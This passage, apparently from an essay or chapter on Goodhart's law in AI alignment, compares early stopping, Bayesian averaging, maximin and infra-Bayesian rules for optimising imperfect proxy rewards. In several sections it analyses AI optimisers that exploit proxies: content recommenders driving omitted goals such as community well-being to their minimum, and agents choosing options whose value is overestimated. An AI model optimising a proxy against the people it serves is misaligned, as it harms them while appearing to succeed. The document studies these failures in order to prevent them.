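If true utility first rises and then falls as a system optimises its proxy, the designers could also stop optimising before the fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop that doesn't require seeing the true reward.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with an angle between them.

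Training on the proxy starts inside the solid and moves straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's direction is below 90 degrees, the true reward also rises. When the path hits a face, it turns and follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. After enough turns, the path may be moving in a direction that lowers the true reward.

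Suppose the designers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. If the path runs at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as $\varphi + \theta$. The true reward cannot fall as long as this sum is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently $\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta$. It is easy to observe $\cos\varphi$, because it equals the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, divided by the gain from moving the same distance straight in the proxy's direction. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as this ratio falls below $\sin\theta$. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, the system stops when progress on the proxy drops below half its maximum rate.

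Suppose the path runs along a face at 70 degrees to the proxy, where the ratio is 0.34. If $\theta$ is 15 degrees, $\sin\theta$ is 0.26 and training can continue. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training must stop, because the true reward might be 100 degrees away from the current direction. The true reward might also be only 40 degrees away, in which case stopping gives up real gains. Like the KL penalty, the rule is a form of worst-case planning. If the proxy's rate of gain never increases along the path, the rule picks the point on the path with the best worst-case true reward over all rewards within $\theta$ of the proxy.

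Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without early stopping, and in none with it. However, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule has to stop optimisation whenever any permitted reward would start to fall, even if most would keep rising.

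The stopping rule also depends on the designers' estimate of $\theta$. They might base it on the amount of training data, or pay experts to judge a sample of behaviour. An estimate that is too high makes the system stop too soon and lose reward. If the estimate is too low, the true reward can in the worst case fall as far as it would have with no stopping rule.

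## When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Averaging is guaranteed to be the best rule only if the agent's probabilities are right, and even Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem assumes that the agent gives the true world-model nonzero probability. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski asks how well the Bayesian remedy works without such assumptions.

Demski begins with the intuition that averaging slightly wrong functions only produces another slightly wrong function. The average may be closer to the truth than its components and so withstand a stronger search. But he considers this a difference of degree, and would expect the average to fail about as badly under enough optimisation pressure.

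Averaging the candidate hypotheses reduces error less when they share errors. If 25 candidates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.2. If they also share an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, adding more candidates will never bring that standard deviation below 0.5.

### What Bayesian learning guarantees

*Realizability* is the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true and has nonzero prior probability. *Embedded Agency* gives a general reason to doubt it. A real agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't hold an exact model of that world, especially one that includes the agent itself.

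Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee without realizability. If hypothesis $h$ has prior probability $\pi(h)$, the agent's overall probability for any sequence of evidence $e$ is at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$, because $h$ is one term in the average. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln P(e) \;\le\; -\ln h(e) + \ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

The left-hand side is a standard measure of prediction error, so the agent predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis, however wrong all its hypotheses are. If the best hypothesis has a prior of 0.001, the agent's total extra error is at most 6.9 nats over its lifetime.

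This covers only predictions. *Embedded Agency* points out that without realizability, the posterior may oscillate forever, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causal structure may all be bad. Even for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, the known results about good actions assume realizability.

Suppose a person chooses tea and coffee equally often, at random. An agent has two hypotheses, that the person chooses tea 60% of the time or 40% of the time. After 10,000 choices, the two totals typically differ by about 100. Each surplus cup of tea multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, so a surplus of 100 gives odds of about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to one, and the agent is practically certain that the person prefers tea. But the surplus will eventually reverse, and the agent will become just as certain about coffee. The agent never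 settles on either hypothesis, however much evidence it sees, because neither is true. Demski worries that learning about human values may swing back and forth in the same way if people have no single utility function to find.

An agent's estimates are *calibrated* if the options it values at 10 are worth 10 on average, and likewise for every other value. If the truth is among the agent's hypotheses (realizability), Bayesian learning makes its estimates calibrated in the long run. Otherwise, a bias can persist through any amount of evidence. For example, an agent might consider only two hypotheses, that its scores are accurate on average or that they are always 10 points too high. In fact, scores below 90 are accurate and scores above 90 are 10 points too high. If results vary around the scores with a standard deviation of 10, each option scoring below 90 supports the first hypothesis about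 as strongly as each option scoring above 90 supports the second. After 1,000 options below 90 and 20 above, the agent is nearly certain that its scores are accurate, so it keeps overestimating the high-scoring options, which are the ones it is most likely to choose.

A calibrated learner would check its highest estimates against results separately from the rest and correct them. In Demski's example, an agent's options with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. Once the agent corrects these estimates, it may prefer an option estimated at 0.989. Demski concludes that calibration helps more than Bayesian updating against regressional Goodhart, where the proxy is the goal plus noise. Bayesian updating is neither necessary nor sufficient for calibration. For example, logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved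 them, is calibrated but not Bayesian.

Calibration has limits too. A learner becomes calibrated only after enough experience, so it may still be wrong about extreme options it has rarely or never seen. It also needs to find out what some of its choices were really worth, and in value learning the true utility may never appear in the data.

### The curse one level up

The *AISC team report* found that ideal Bayesian reasoning beats Goodhart's law, but also described how the problem can return. Real agents cannot compute the ideal posterior, so they maximise expected utility under an estimate of it. That expected utility is a new proxy, and maximising it will favour options where the estimate is too optimistic.

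In the two-option shrinkage example, option A had an estimate of 3 with a noise standard deviation of 2, and its corrected value was 0.6, compared with 1.6 for option B. If the agent wrongly believes that A's noise standard deviation is only 0.5, it multiplies 3 by 0.8 instead of 0.2. It then values A at 2.4 and chooses it. On average it gets 1.8 less than it expected, and 1.0 less than B would have given.

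When an agent chooses among more options, rarer mistakes in its beliefs are enough to mislead it. Suppose there are 1,000 options whose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent believes that the noise in every estimate has standard deviation 0.5, and it is right about 990 of them. For the other ten, the noise has standard deviation 5. The highest estimate among the 990 is typically about 3.6, and the highest among the ten is about 7.9, so the agent chooses one of the ten more than 90% of the time. After correcting for the noise it expects, it typically values its choice at about 6.3, but the expected true value is about 0.3.

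The agent could also represent its uncertainty about the noise. The AI Safety Camp team replies that this wider set of beliefs is another estimate, so the same problem appears at a third level and at every level after that. The team hopes that the first round of Bayesian reasoning narrows the gap, but suspects that further rounds help little. It argues that an agent that can improve its estimate by adding another level must have estimated badly to begin with.

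That seems too pessimistic about the second round. In the example, an agent that allowed a 1% chance of a noise of 5 would recognise an estimate of 7.9 as almost certainly one of the noisy ones, value that option at 0.3 and choose another. The extra level works well when the agent has thought of the right kind of mistake. *Embedded Agency* asks whether any prior can anticipate the problems with a proposal that a search has optimised to look good to that prior. The paper suggests that a human's judgement should not be trusted under those conditions, and that the difficulty would probably remain even if a machine judged value exactly as a human does.

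### Outvoting the true goal

Averaging can also favour an action that is bad under the true goal when that goal is among the hypotheses. Suppose an agent has five candidate utility functions with a weight of 0.2 each. Some action is worth +1 under four of them and −3.9 under the fifth, which is the true one. Doing nothing is worth 0 under all five. The action's average value is 0.8 − 0.78 = +0.02, so an agent that averages will take it. A maximin agent compares the worst cases, −3.9 and 0, and does nothing.

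As Demski explains, a candidate's weight determines how much loss on that candidate the agent will accept in exchange for gains on the others. The weight does not guarantee the candidate a share of the outcome. If the true goal has a weight of 0.2, the agent will accept a loss of almost four points on it for a one-point gain on every other candidate.

He concludes that the true goal needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. To see why, put every candidate on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $w$ be the weight of the true one. Some available option gives the true goal a score of 1, so its average is at least $w$. An option that gives the true goal only $x$ has an average of at most $wx + (1-w)$. The agent can therefore choose it only if

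$$x \;\ge\; \frac{2w-1}{w}.$$

If the true goal has a weight of 0.9, its score is guaranteed to be at least 0.89. The guaranteed minimum falls to 0.33 at a weight of 0.6, and at 0.5 or less the score may be zero.

This is the worst case, and Demski says that calling it improbable requires an assumption about what highly optimised options look like. The result is much better if we assume that the five candidates score each of a million plans independently, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest average score then averages about 2.2, and its expected score on the true goal is also about 2.2. That is less than half of the 4.9 that the best plan for the true goal would score, but the chance of a score below zero is under 1%. Under this assumption, a weight of 0.2 on the true goal is enough for a decent result, but if the true goal were missing from the set and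 unrelated to the candidates, the expected score would be zero.

But goals that compete for the same resources are not independent, and strong optimisation may lead to outcomes where they conflict. In the comments, Demski describes candidates that all fit the same human feedback. Their scores mostly agree on familiar plans and differ more on unfamiliar ones. There are far more unfamiliar plans, so a powerful search is likely to find one that several candidates score extraordinarily highly. Those scores can then outweigh a very low score from another candidate.

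As an alternative, he mentions multiplying the utilities instead of adding them, with each candidate's weight as an exponent. This gives more influence to the candidate that scores the action low, since an option with zero utility under any one candidate scores zero overall. Suppose doing nothing has utility 4 under every candidate in the example above, and the action changes this to 5 under four of them and 0.1 under the true one. The weighted product is $5^{0.8} \times 0.1^{0.2} = 2.3$, well below 4, so the agent refuses. But the result depends on where zero is set, much as maximin's depended on its reference point. If doing nothing had utility 1,000 under every candidate and the gains and losses stayed the same, the agent would accept.

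### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong agreed in the comments that the Bayesian argument needs realizability, and he proposes to guarantee it by defining a person's preferences as the output of a specified process. This process uses stated "normative assumptions" to infer the person's values from observations of them. If the set of possible outputs is large enough, it contains the correct answer by definition.

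This makes the assumption true of whatever the process defines. The process may still define the wrong thing, for example because its assumptions treat a habit as a preference. Demski thought that assuming the truth may be missing would lead to a more robust process. The set may have to be smaller than Armstrong wants, and people may not have exact utility functions at all.

Armstrong responds to the point about the complexity of the world by arguing that a value learner doesn't need to foresee every problem. It only needs values that let it recognise a problem if one comes up, just as a person can object to a new kind of cruelty without having imagined it beforehand.

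Armstrong also argues that the threshold of one half holds only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If human values are *fragile*, so that losing one key ingredient ruins the outcome, the true candidate will have very large losses, which can outweigh the other candidates' gains in the average. In the five-candidate example, a loss of 20 instead of 3.9 would lower the average to −3.2, and the averaging agent would refuse. He suggests building fragility into each candidate by making it behave roughly like the minimum of many features, so that a high score on one cannot make up for a disastrous score on another.

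Demski agreed that more assumptions are needed, but was reluctant to make assumptions about resources. He preferred to rely on the overlap between candidates that come from the same data, since it should be fairly hard to satisfy some of them while completely failing the rest. He doubted this would be enough.

Fragility is a strong reply to the problem of outvoting, because a minority candidate can still sway the average by assigning a large loss. It also makes averaging behave more like maximin, as Armstrong's use of a minimum suggests. But it works only for features that somebody has listed.

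### When every hypothesis omits the same thing

A conservative rule can also fail if its hypotheses are wrong. Suppose all five candidates leave out the same variable, and each assigns +1 to an action that is worth −100 to the people the system serves. The average and the minimum are both +1, so both agents take the action. Learned reward models in an ensemble can share this kind of error.

Maximin does not strictly need the true function among its candidates. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that it is enough if every plan that is unacceptable under the true preferences is also unacceptable under at least one candidate. Different candidates can rule out different plans, and each may be wrong about almost everything else. This condition is weaker than realizability, and it protects a worst-case planner much better than an averaging one, because high scores from other candidates can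 outweigh a low score in an average. Neither planner is protected from a danger that no candidate penalises.

Reward functions probably leave things out most of the time. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them to contracts, which rarely cover every situation, and argues that designers should plan for the machine's objective to always differ from people's. In his remark about unconstrained variables, Russell predicts what happens when it does, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of his prediction in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

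In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The robot's proxy covers only some of the attributes. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could slightly reduce a missing attribute and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so it would not have finished optimising.

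Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. The following path uses illustrative starting values and takes zero as the lowest possible level.

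| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile, because the system reduces plentiful attributes to increase scarce ones. After the midpoint, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good.

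The final state need not be bad, since the omitted attributes may matter little or have a tolerable minimum. The main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy of this kind will eventually bring true utility below any given level, however low. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that without the first condition the result fails for some incomplete proxy.

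Diminishing returns help to satisfy the first condition. In Armstrong's examples they protected neglected goals, but only because the agent had those goals on its list. When a goal is missing from the list, diminishing returns make the loss worse. The system keeps increasing attributes that people already have plenty of, where another unit does them little good, by reducing something they increasingly lack.

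A maximin planner can accept a disaster if its hypotheses are too narrow, so a cautious designer might add hypotheses in which unlisted attributes matter. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this makes pure maximin useless. However briefly a robot runs, it might destroy a huge amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The plan with the best worst case is therefore to switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero.

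Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider requiring the robot to leave unchanged all attributes that the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. But they acknowledge that this is hard to do robustly, and a designer who can't list the attributes will have trouble telling the robot to preserve them.

A quantilizer has an advantage here because its bound also covers harms that none of the hypotheses include. Demski finds it appealing that a quantilizer can safely optimise harder as the designers become more confident in the proxy. His intuition, which he says may be wrong, is that any imperfect knowledge of human values justifies only a limited amount of optimisation, however carefully the agent represents its uncertainty.

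### Infra-Bayesianism

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is meant to make realizability easier to satisfy by changing what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest *Knightian*, meaning uncertain without any probabilities. The agent judges each action by how well it does under the worst distribution in the set for that action.

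Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but nobody can write down the exact probabilities of what people will do. The robot's hypothesis can instead allow a set of probabilities for people's behaviour. The hypothesis counts as true if the real probabilities are always in that set, even if they change from day to day or in response to the robot. Several hypotheses can be true at once, some more specific than others.

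They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is how far its total reward falls short of a benchmark. For a hypothesis $M$ that gives a set of distributions $M(a)$ for each action $a$, the benchmark per step is the maximin value

$$\max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} E_\mu[r],$$

where $r$ is the reward. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis must eventually do about as well, on average, as the best benchmark among all the true ones.

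For instance, a robot can take a corridor for a guaranteed reward of 0.6, or cross a lobby for a reward between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the people there. If that is all it knows, the benchmark is 0.6, and it takes the corridor. But suppose the people always make way, so the lobby never yields less than 0.8. If the robot's hypotheses include this narrower range, the benchmark rises to 0.8, and the robot must learn to use the lobby. So it can plan for the worst case without having to assume forever that people will be as unhelpful as possible.

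The mathematical results are mostly about how fast such an agent can learn. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives an algorithm for repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs, with bounds on its regret. Appel and Kosoy improve the upper bound so that it grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of the square of the dimension. They also study tasks repeated in episodes, with a limited number of situations and actions. Their bound on total regret over $T$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, while the earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on average regret falls by a factor of about 10, compared with about 4.6 before. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match its bound.

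Planning for the worst case over a set creates a difficulty when new evidence comes in. For example, an urn might contain 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Bet A pays 1 if the ball drawn is red or green, and bet B pays 1 if it is blue or green. Before the draw, A has a one-third chance of winning in its worst case, where there are no green balls. B has a two-thirds chance whatever the proportions, so a maximin agent prefers B.

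Now somebody looks at the ball and says that it isn't green. If the agent updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and then takes the worst case, A still has at least a one-third chance, but B might have none, because there may be no blue balls. So the agent switches to A. It knew beforehand that it might hear this, so it has abandoned its own plan. Such an agent could lose money by paying to switch.

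The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by remembering what each plan would have earned in the cases that the evidence has ruled out. Let $L$ be 1 in the cases that fit the evidence and 0 elsewhere, and let $f$ be the payoff of a plan. Before any rescaling, each distribution $\mu$ values the plan at

$$E_\mu[L f] + E_\mu[(1-L)f].$$

The first term is what the plan can still earn, and the second is a fixed offset for what it would have earned otherwise. If the proportion of green balls is $g$, bet A is worth $1/3 + g$ and bet B is worth $(2/3 - g) + g$. The worst cases are still $1/3$ for A and $2/3$ for B, so the agent keeps B. With only one distribution, both bets would have the same offset, so it could not affect the choice, and rescaling would give ordinary Bayes' rule.

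In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. The agent stores only the corner points of each set, because the worst case is always at one of them and the update creates no new ones. So far it handles only small problems in which earlier choices don't change the situation. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, they report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents. A worst-case rule is designed to achieve this, so the test mainly shows that the method can run.

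They also tried Newcomb's problem, where no hypothesis about a fixed environment can be right because the environment depends on how the agent decides. One box visibly contains $1,000. Another contains $1 million only if an accurate predictor expected the agent to leave the first box alone. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the second box, which is the strategy that earns the most. This matters for agents that deal with people, who may also anticipate what those agents will do.

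Infra-Bayesianism assumes less about the world, but in Appel and Kosoy's framework the agent knows the reward function. If a recommender's reward omits the community's well-being, a guarantee about its worst-case reward does not extend to well-being. A designer could try to include uncertainty about values among the hypotheses, but the agent would then need evidence about a reward it cannot observe, and the regret bounds do not cover that case.

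### Correcting for the size of the search

Roger Dearnaley proposes a correction for the optimiser's curse that depends on how many options the agent compares. An ideal Bayesian agent would not need it, because shrinkage gives each option the same corrected value however many options there are. But a real agent only approximates Bayesian reasoning, so its calculated utilities still contain errors, and searching more options turns up larger ones.

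Dearnaley proposes that the agent estimate the standard deviation of the error in each option's estimated utility, then subtract a multiple of it before choosing. Among 40 options with independent, normally distributed errors, about one will be overestimated by two standard deviations or more, so he subtracts two. By the same reasoning, 200,000 options call for subtracting about 4.4. Only options with a real chance of being chosen should count, so the agent can discard the rest and use a smaller multiple. If the options share most of their errors, the effective number of options is smaller still. The agent subtracts nothing for known randomness, such as the toss of a fair coin, because it isn't an error in the estimate.

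Dearnaley's first impression was that infra-Bayesianism is a formal version of the same idea. Both mark down options whose value depends on doubtful hypotheses. However, his penalty grows with the number of options, while an infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case in its set even when comparing only two options.

In Arbital's ten-action example, the estimates of the bad actions are 50 times as noisy as those of the good ones. Suppose the agent penalises each estimate by 1.5 standard deviations of that estimate's error, which is about how large the largest of ten errors typically is. The best-looking bad action then drops from about 96 to −54, while the best-looking good one drops only from 12 to 9. With this penalty, the agent chooses a bad action about one time in six, instead of nine times in ten. Shrinkage towards a sensible prior reduces that to less than one time in a hundred, but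 the penalty needs no prior over the true values.

Dearnaley's correction does need roughly correct error bars. In the two-option example, the agent that mistook A's noise for 0.5 would calculate the same remaining uncertainty for both options, a standard deviation of about 0.45. The correction would then subtract the same amount from both, and the agent would still choose A.

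## Can every reason for caution be written into a prior?

Armstrong thinks a designer with a good reason for using a conservative rule should put that reason into the agent's utility function and keep averaging. He argues for this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* by modelling an agent that has a complete list of the variables people might care about but doesn't know which matter.

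### Valuable, necessary and disastrous variables

The model sorts the variables into sets. Those in $V_1$ may be valuable, meaning that more is always better at a constant rate. Those in $V_2$ may be necessary, meaning that everything in $V_1$ is worthless if one of them is lost. The existence of conscious minds might be one such variable. Those in $V_3$ may be disastrous when they go negative, and Armstrong's example is suffering. A variable can be in several sets. Happiness could be in $V_1$ and, with a shifted zero point, in $V_3$, so that more of it is better but a very low level is a catastrophe.

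Each set $V_i$ has $N_i$ members, of which only $n_i$ really count. A guess $\sigma$ picks out $n_i$ members from each set, and the utility function for that guess is

$$U_\sigma = \Big(\sum_{v_1 \in \sigma_1} v_1\Big)\prod_{v_2 \in \sigma_2} H(v_2) \;-\; \sum_{v_3 \in \sigma_3} e^{-v_3}.$$

$H(v_2)$ is 1 if $v_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so losing a single necessity reduces the first sum to zero. The exponential is negligible when $v_3$ is well above zero and enormous when $v_3$ is well below zero.

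If the agent has no idea which guess is right, it gives them all the same probability, and the Bayesian mix $U$ is their plain average. While every candidate in $V_2$ is positive, this works out as

$$U = \frac{n_1}{N_1}\sum_{v_1 \in V_1} v_1 \;-\; \frac{n_3}{N_3}\sum_{v_3 \in V_3} e^{-v_3}.$$

If one candidate in $V_2$ goes negative, the first term is multiplied by $1 - n_2/N_2$, the probability that this candidate wasn't necessary. The conservative alternative is to maximise the lowest utility, $\mu = \min_\sigma U_\sigma$.

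Suppose there are four possibly valuable variables, at levels 2, 4, 6 and 8, and two of them are actually valuable. There are also five possibly necessary variables, all positive, of which one is actually necessary, and four possibly disastrous variables, all at 5, of which one is actually disastrous.

| Situation | Bayesian mix U | Minimum μ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| The highest valuable variable rises from 8 to 12 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
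| One disastrous variable falls to −3 | 5.0 | −14.1 |
| One necessary variable goes negative | 8.0 | 0.0 |

Both functions penalise the possible disaster heavily, and the penalties differ only by the constant factor $n_3/N_3$. Unlike the other function, $\mu$ counts only the lowest two valuable variables, so it ignores a gain in the highest. Armstrong considers ignoring that gain a plain mistake. He put variables in $V_1$ because people are willing to trade them off against each other, and any variable that deserves special protection at low levels should also be in another set.

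The last row matters most. Once one necessary variable is negative, $\mu$ is about zero however large the others are. An agent that maximises $\mu$ would accept a plan that cuts all four valuable variables to a thousandth of their levels for a one-in-a-billion chance of restoring the lost one. The plan raises the average value of $\mu$ slightly, while $U$ falls from 8 to about 0.001. The agent will give up any amount of $U$, because its calculation leaves out the loss.

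Before anything has gone wrong, the same agent protects every candidate as if all of them were necessary. Armstrong imagines a trillion trillion candidates, only one of which counts, and an agent that refuses to risk any of them for any gain. Leaving out implausible hypotheses, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does, would not help much here, because the hypotheses about which candidate counts are all equally probable. An agent that is 95% pessimistic would still keep about 95% of them.

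But the averaging agent also takes risks that many people would refuse. In the table's example, it will sacrifice a possibly necessary variable if doing so raises the valuable total by more than 25%, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. It will sacrifice four of the five if the total rises more than fivefold, even though this leaves an 80% chance that the future is worth nothing. It does this because the model assumes that value increases with $V_1$ at a constant rate. A designer who dislikes these choices can build in diminishing returns, but only if they anticipate the problem.

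According to Armstrong, if the designers leave a variable out of $U$, or list a necessary one as merely valuable, the agent may destroy it, which is another instance of Goodhart's law. Errors in the numbers $n_i$ only rescale parts of the utility function, and he expects this to do little harm. In the example, setting $n_2$ to 2 instead of 1 changes the factor for a lost variable from 0.8 to 0.6. He considers this tolerance an improvement on the usual situation in alignment, where almost any sloppiness is fatal.

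### Turning a reason into a penalty

Armstrong's key argument is that any good reason to maximise $\mu$ can be used to design a better $U$. The designers might fear that $U$ goes badly wrong in some circumstance they haven't allowed for, but they need grounds for thinking that $\mu$ would do better there. They can use those grounds, perhaps a theorem that limits how much a minimum can lose, to improve $U$. Similarly, if someone objects that the mix suffers from problem P, the designers can ask how bad P is and how much people would give up to avoid it. They can then include the answer in the mix, where the agent can weigh it against everything else.

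Armstrong admits that his comparison was unfair, because he built the utilities $U_\sigma$ with some care so that their average would behave well, then took a hard minimum over the same functions. Someone who wanted a good $\mu$ would design functions suited to a minimum and think about the trade-offs between them, and he expects that work to converge on building $U$. He describes his general claim, that a Bayesian mix can always do as well or better, as "not fully proven". He also allows that, in practice, people may be too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, in which case a crude minimum would be safer than an elaborate average full of mistakes.

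In one sense the claim is true almost by definition. Armstrong's $\mu$ gives every outcome a number, so it is itself a utility function, though an unusual one, and an agent that maximises the average value of $\mu$ is an expected-utility maximiser. The designers could add $\mu$ to the list of candidate utility functions and give it as much prior weight as they like.

That doesn't work for the rules in Cohen and Hutter's agent or Alice's robot, because they take the minimum over whole plans instead of single outcomes. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 under the first of two hypotheses and 0 under the second, and another is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. The worst case of each outcome is 0, so a coin flip between them has an average $\mu$ of 0. But the plan to flip the coin is worth 5 on average under either hypothesis, so its worst case is 5. No utility function over outcomes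 can assign 0 to both outcomes and 5 to an even chance of them. A rule of this kind can therefore be Bayesian only if its caution comes from the prior.

### Wald's theorem

A result in statistics seems to show that every reason for caution can be written into a prior. Abraham Wald studied rules for making decisions from data, and compared them by their *risk*, the expected loss under each hypothesis. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule has a risk at least as low under every hypothesis and lower under at least one. A class of rules is *complete* if every rule outside it is beaten in this way by some rule inside it.

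Wald (1950) proved in *Statistical Decision Functions* that, under certain conditions, the rules that minimise average risk for some prior form a complete class. This means that if a conservative rule is not optimal for any prior, a rule that is optimal for some prior does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one.

For maximin (which Wald, working with losses, calls minimax) there is a more specific result. Let $V(\xi, \delta)$ be the average value of rule $\delta$ under prior $\xi$. A *least favourable* prior $\xi_0$ is one under which the best achievable average is as low as possible. Let $\delta_0$ be the maximin rule. Then

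$$V(\xi_0, \delta_0) \;\ge\; \min_\nu V(\nu, \delta_0) \;=\; \max_\delta V(\xi_0, \delta).$$

The first step holds because an average over hypotheses $\nu$ cannot be lower than the minimum. The second is von Neumann's minimax theorem, which here equates the best guaranteed value with the best average value under the least favourable prior. Together they imply that no rule does better than $\delta_0$ under $\xi_0$, so a Bayesian with that prior would choose the maximin rule.

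The minimax theorem always holds when there are finitely many hypotheses and options and the agent may randomise. It can fail with infinitely many. In Wald's example, two players each name a positive whole number and the higher number wins. Neither player can guarantee anything, because any way of choosing a number, random or not, loses almost every time to a high enough reply. Wald ensures that a least favourable prior exists by assuming that the set of hypotheses is compact, which roughly means that a sequence of them can't approach a limit outside the set, and that losses vary smoothly from one hypothesis to the next. Without these assumptions, the maximin rule may be optimal only in the limit of a sequence of priors. The article *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) had already shown that minimax rules exist under rather weak conditions.

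Wald did not think that this made his statisticians Bayesians. He wrote that in many problems we can't assume that a prior exists, or don't know what it is, and he introduced Bayesian rules mainly because his theorems needed them. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one prior to another, since driving across the lava is the best action under a prior too, the one in that example.

Least favourable priors are also strange as beliefs. Another of Wald's theorems implies that such a prior gives no weight to any hypothesis under which the maximin rule does better than in its worst case. In the example with four world-models, Cohen and Hutter's agent chose the familiar plan because the new one did badly under model C. The least favourable prior over the models it kept gives C a probability of 1. An averaging agent would need to give C a probability of at least 0.43 to make the same choice,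 but C's probability given the evidence was 0.12.

### Two menus that need different priors

The least favourable prior depends on the options as well as the hypotheses. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and the first has probability $p$. The notation (10, −8) means an option worth 10 if the first hypothesis is true and −8 if the second is.

| Menu | Maximin's choice | Values of p for which averaging agrees |
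|---|---|---|
| (10, −8), (−8, 10), (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | about 0.47 to 0.53 |
| (10, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 to 0.10 |

In the first menu, the options average $18p - 8$, $10 - 18p$ and 1.5. Maximin chooses the third, which has the highest average only when $p$ is close to one half. In the second menu, the options average $10p$ and 1. Maximin chooses the second, which has the higher average only when $p$ is below 0.1. No single prior therefore produces both of maximin's choices.

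A Bayesian will say that this is a reason to reject maximin, since the available options are not evidence about which hypothesis is true. This objection is strong when the agent faces both menus and the results add up. Choosing by maximin from each menu separately gives a total of 2.5 under either hypothesis. Another agent could take (10, 0) from the second menu and, from the first, take (−8, 10) with probability 5/9 and (1.5, 1.5) with probability 4/9. Its average total would be 6.2 under either hypothesis. The two maximin choices are therefore inadmissible as a pair, as expected from Wald's theorem when no single prior supports both choices.

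An agent that applied maximin once, to the two menus together, would choose this better plan. A single prior, with $p$ at about 0.47, also supports the plan. An agent using maximin can therefore avoid the loss by choosing one policy for all the decisions it will face, instead of making each decision separately.

But designers can choose such a prior only if they know the menus in advance. If only the second menu is offered, an averaging agent with $p = 0.47$ takes (10, 0) and gets nothing if the second hypothesis is true, while a maximin agent is sure of 1. The same difficulty arises with lava. A robot that was certain lava is harmful would always drive round it, as a maximin robot does, but it would also give something up to have the lava removed, which a maximin robot won't do because the lava might be valuable.

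The menus are therefore a stronger objection to the translation than to maximin. In both cases, a maximin agent's beliefs are the same set of priors, which allows $p$ to be anything from 0 to 1. Each menu makes a different prior in the set the worst one, so treating the worst prior as the agent's opinion makes the agent seem to change its mind.

How far Armstrong's argument holds depends on the reason for caution. If the reason is a fact about the world or about people, such as that strange terrain is usually dangerous or that losing consciousness would ruin everything, the designers can write it into the prior, and Armstrong is right that the agent can then weigh it sensibly. It is harder to see how they could include the fear that $p$ itself is unreliable. Suppose they think $p$ is either 0.1 or 0.9 and have no idea which. Averaging gives 0.5, and in a single decision the agent behaves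 exactly as it would if 0.5 were the chance of heads on a coin it had tested a million times. To quantify the problem, as Armstrong suggests, the designers would need a probability for it, which they don't have.

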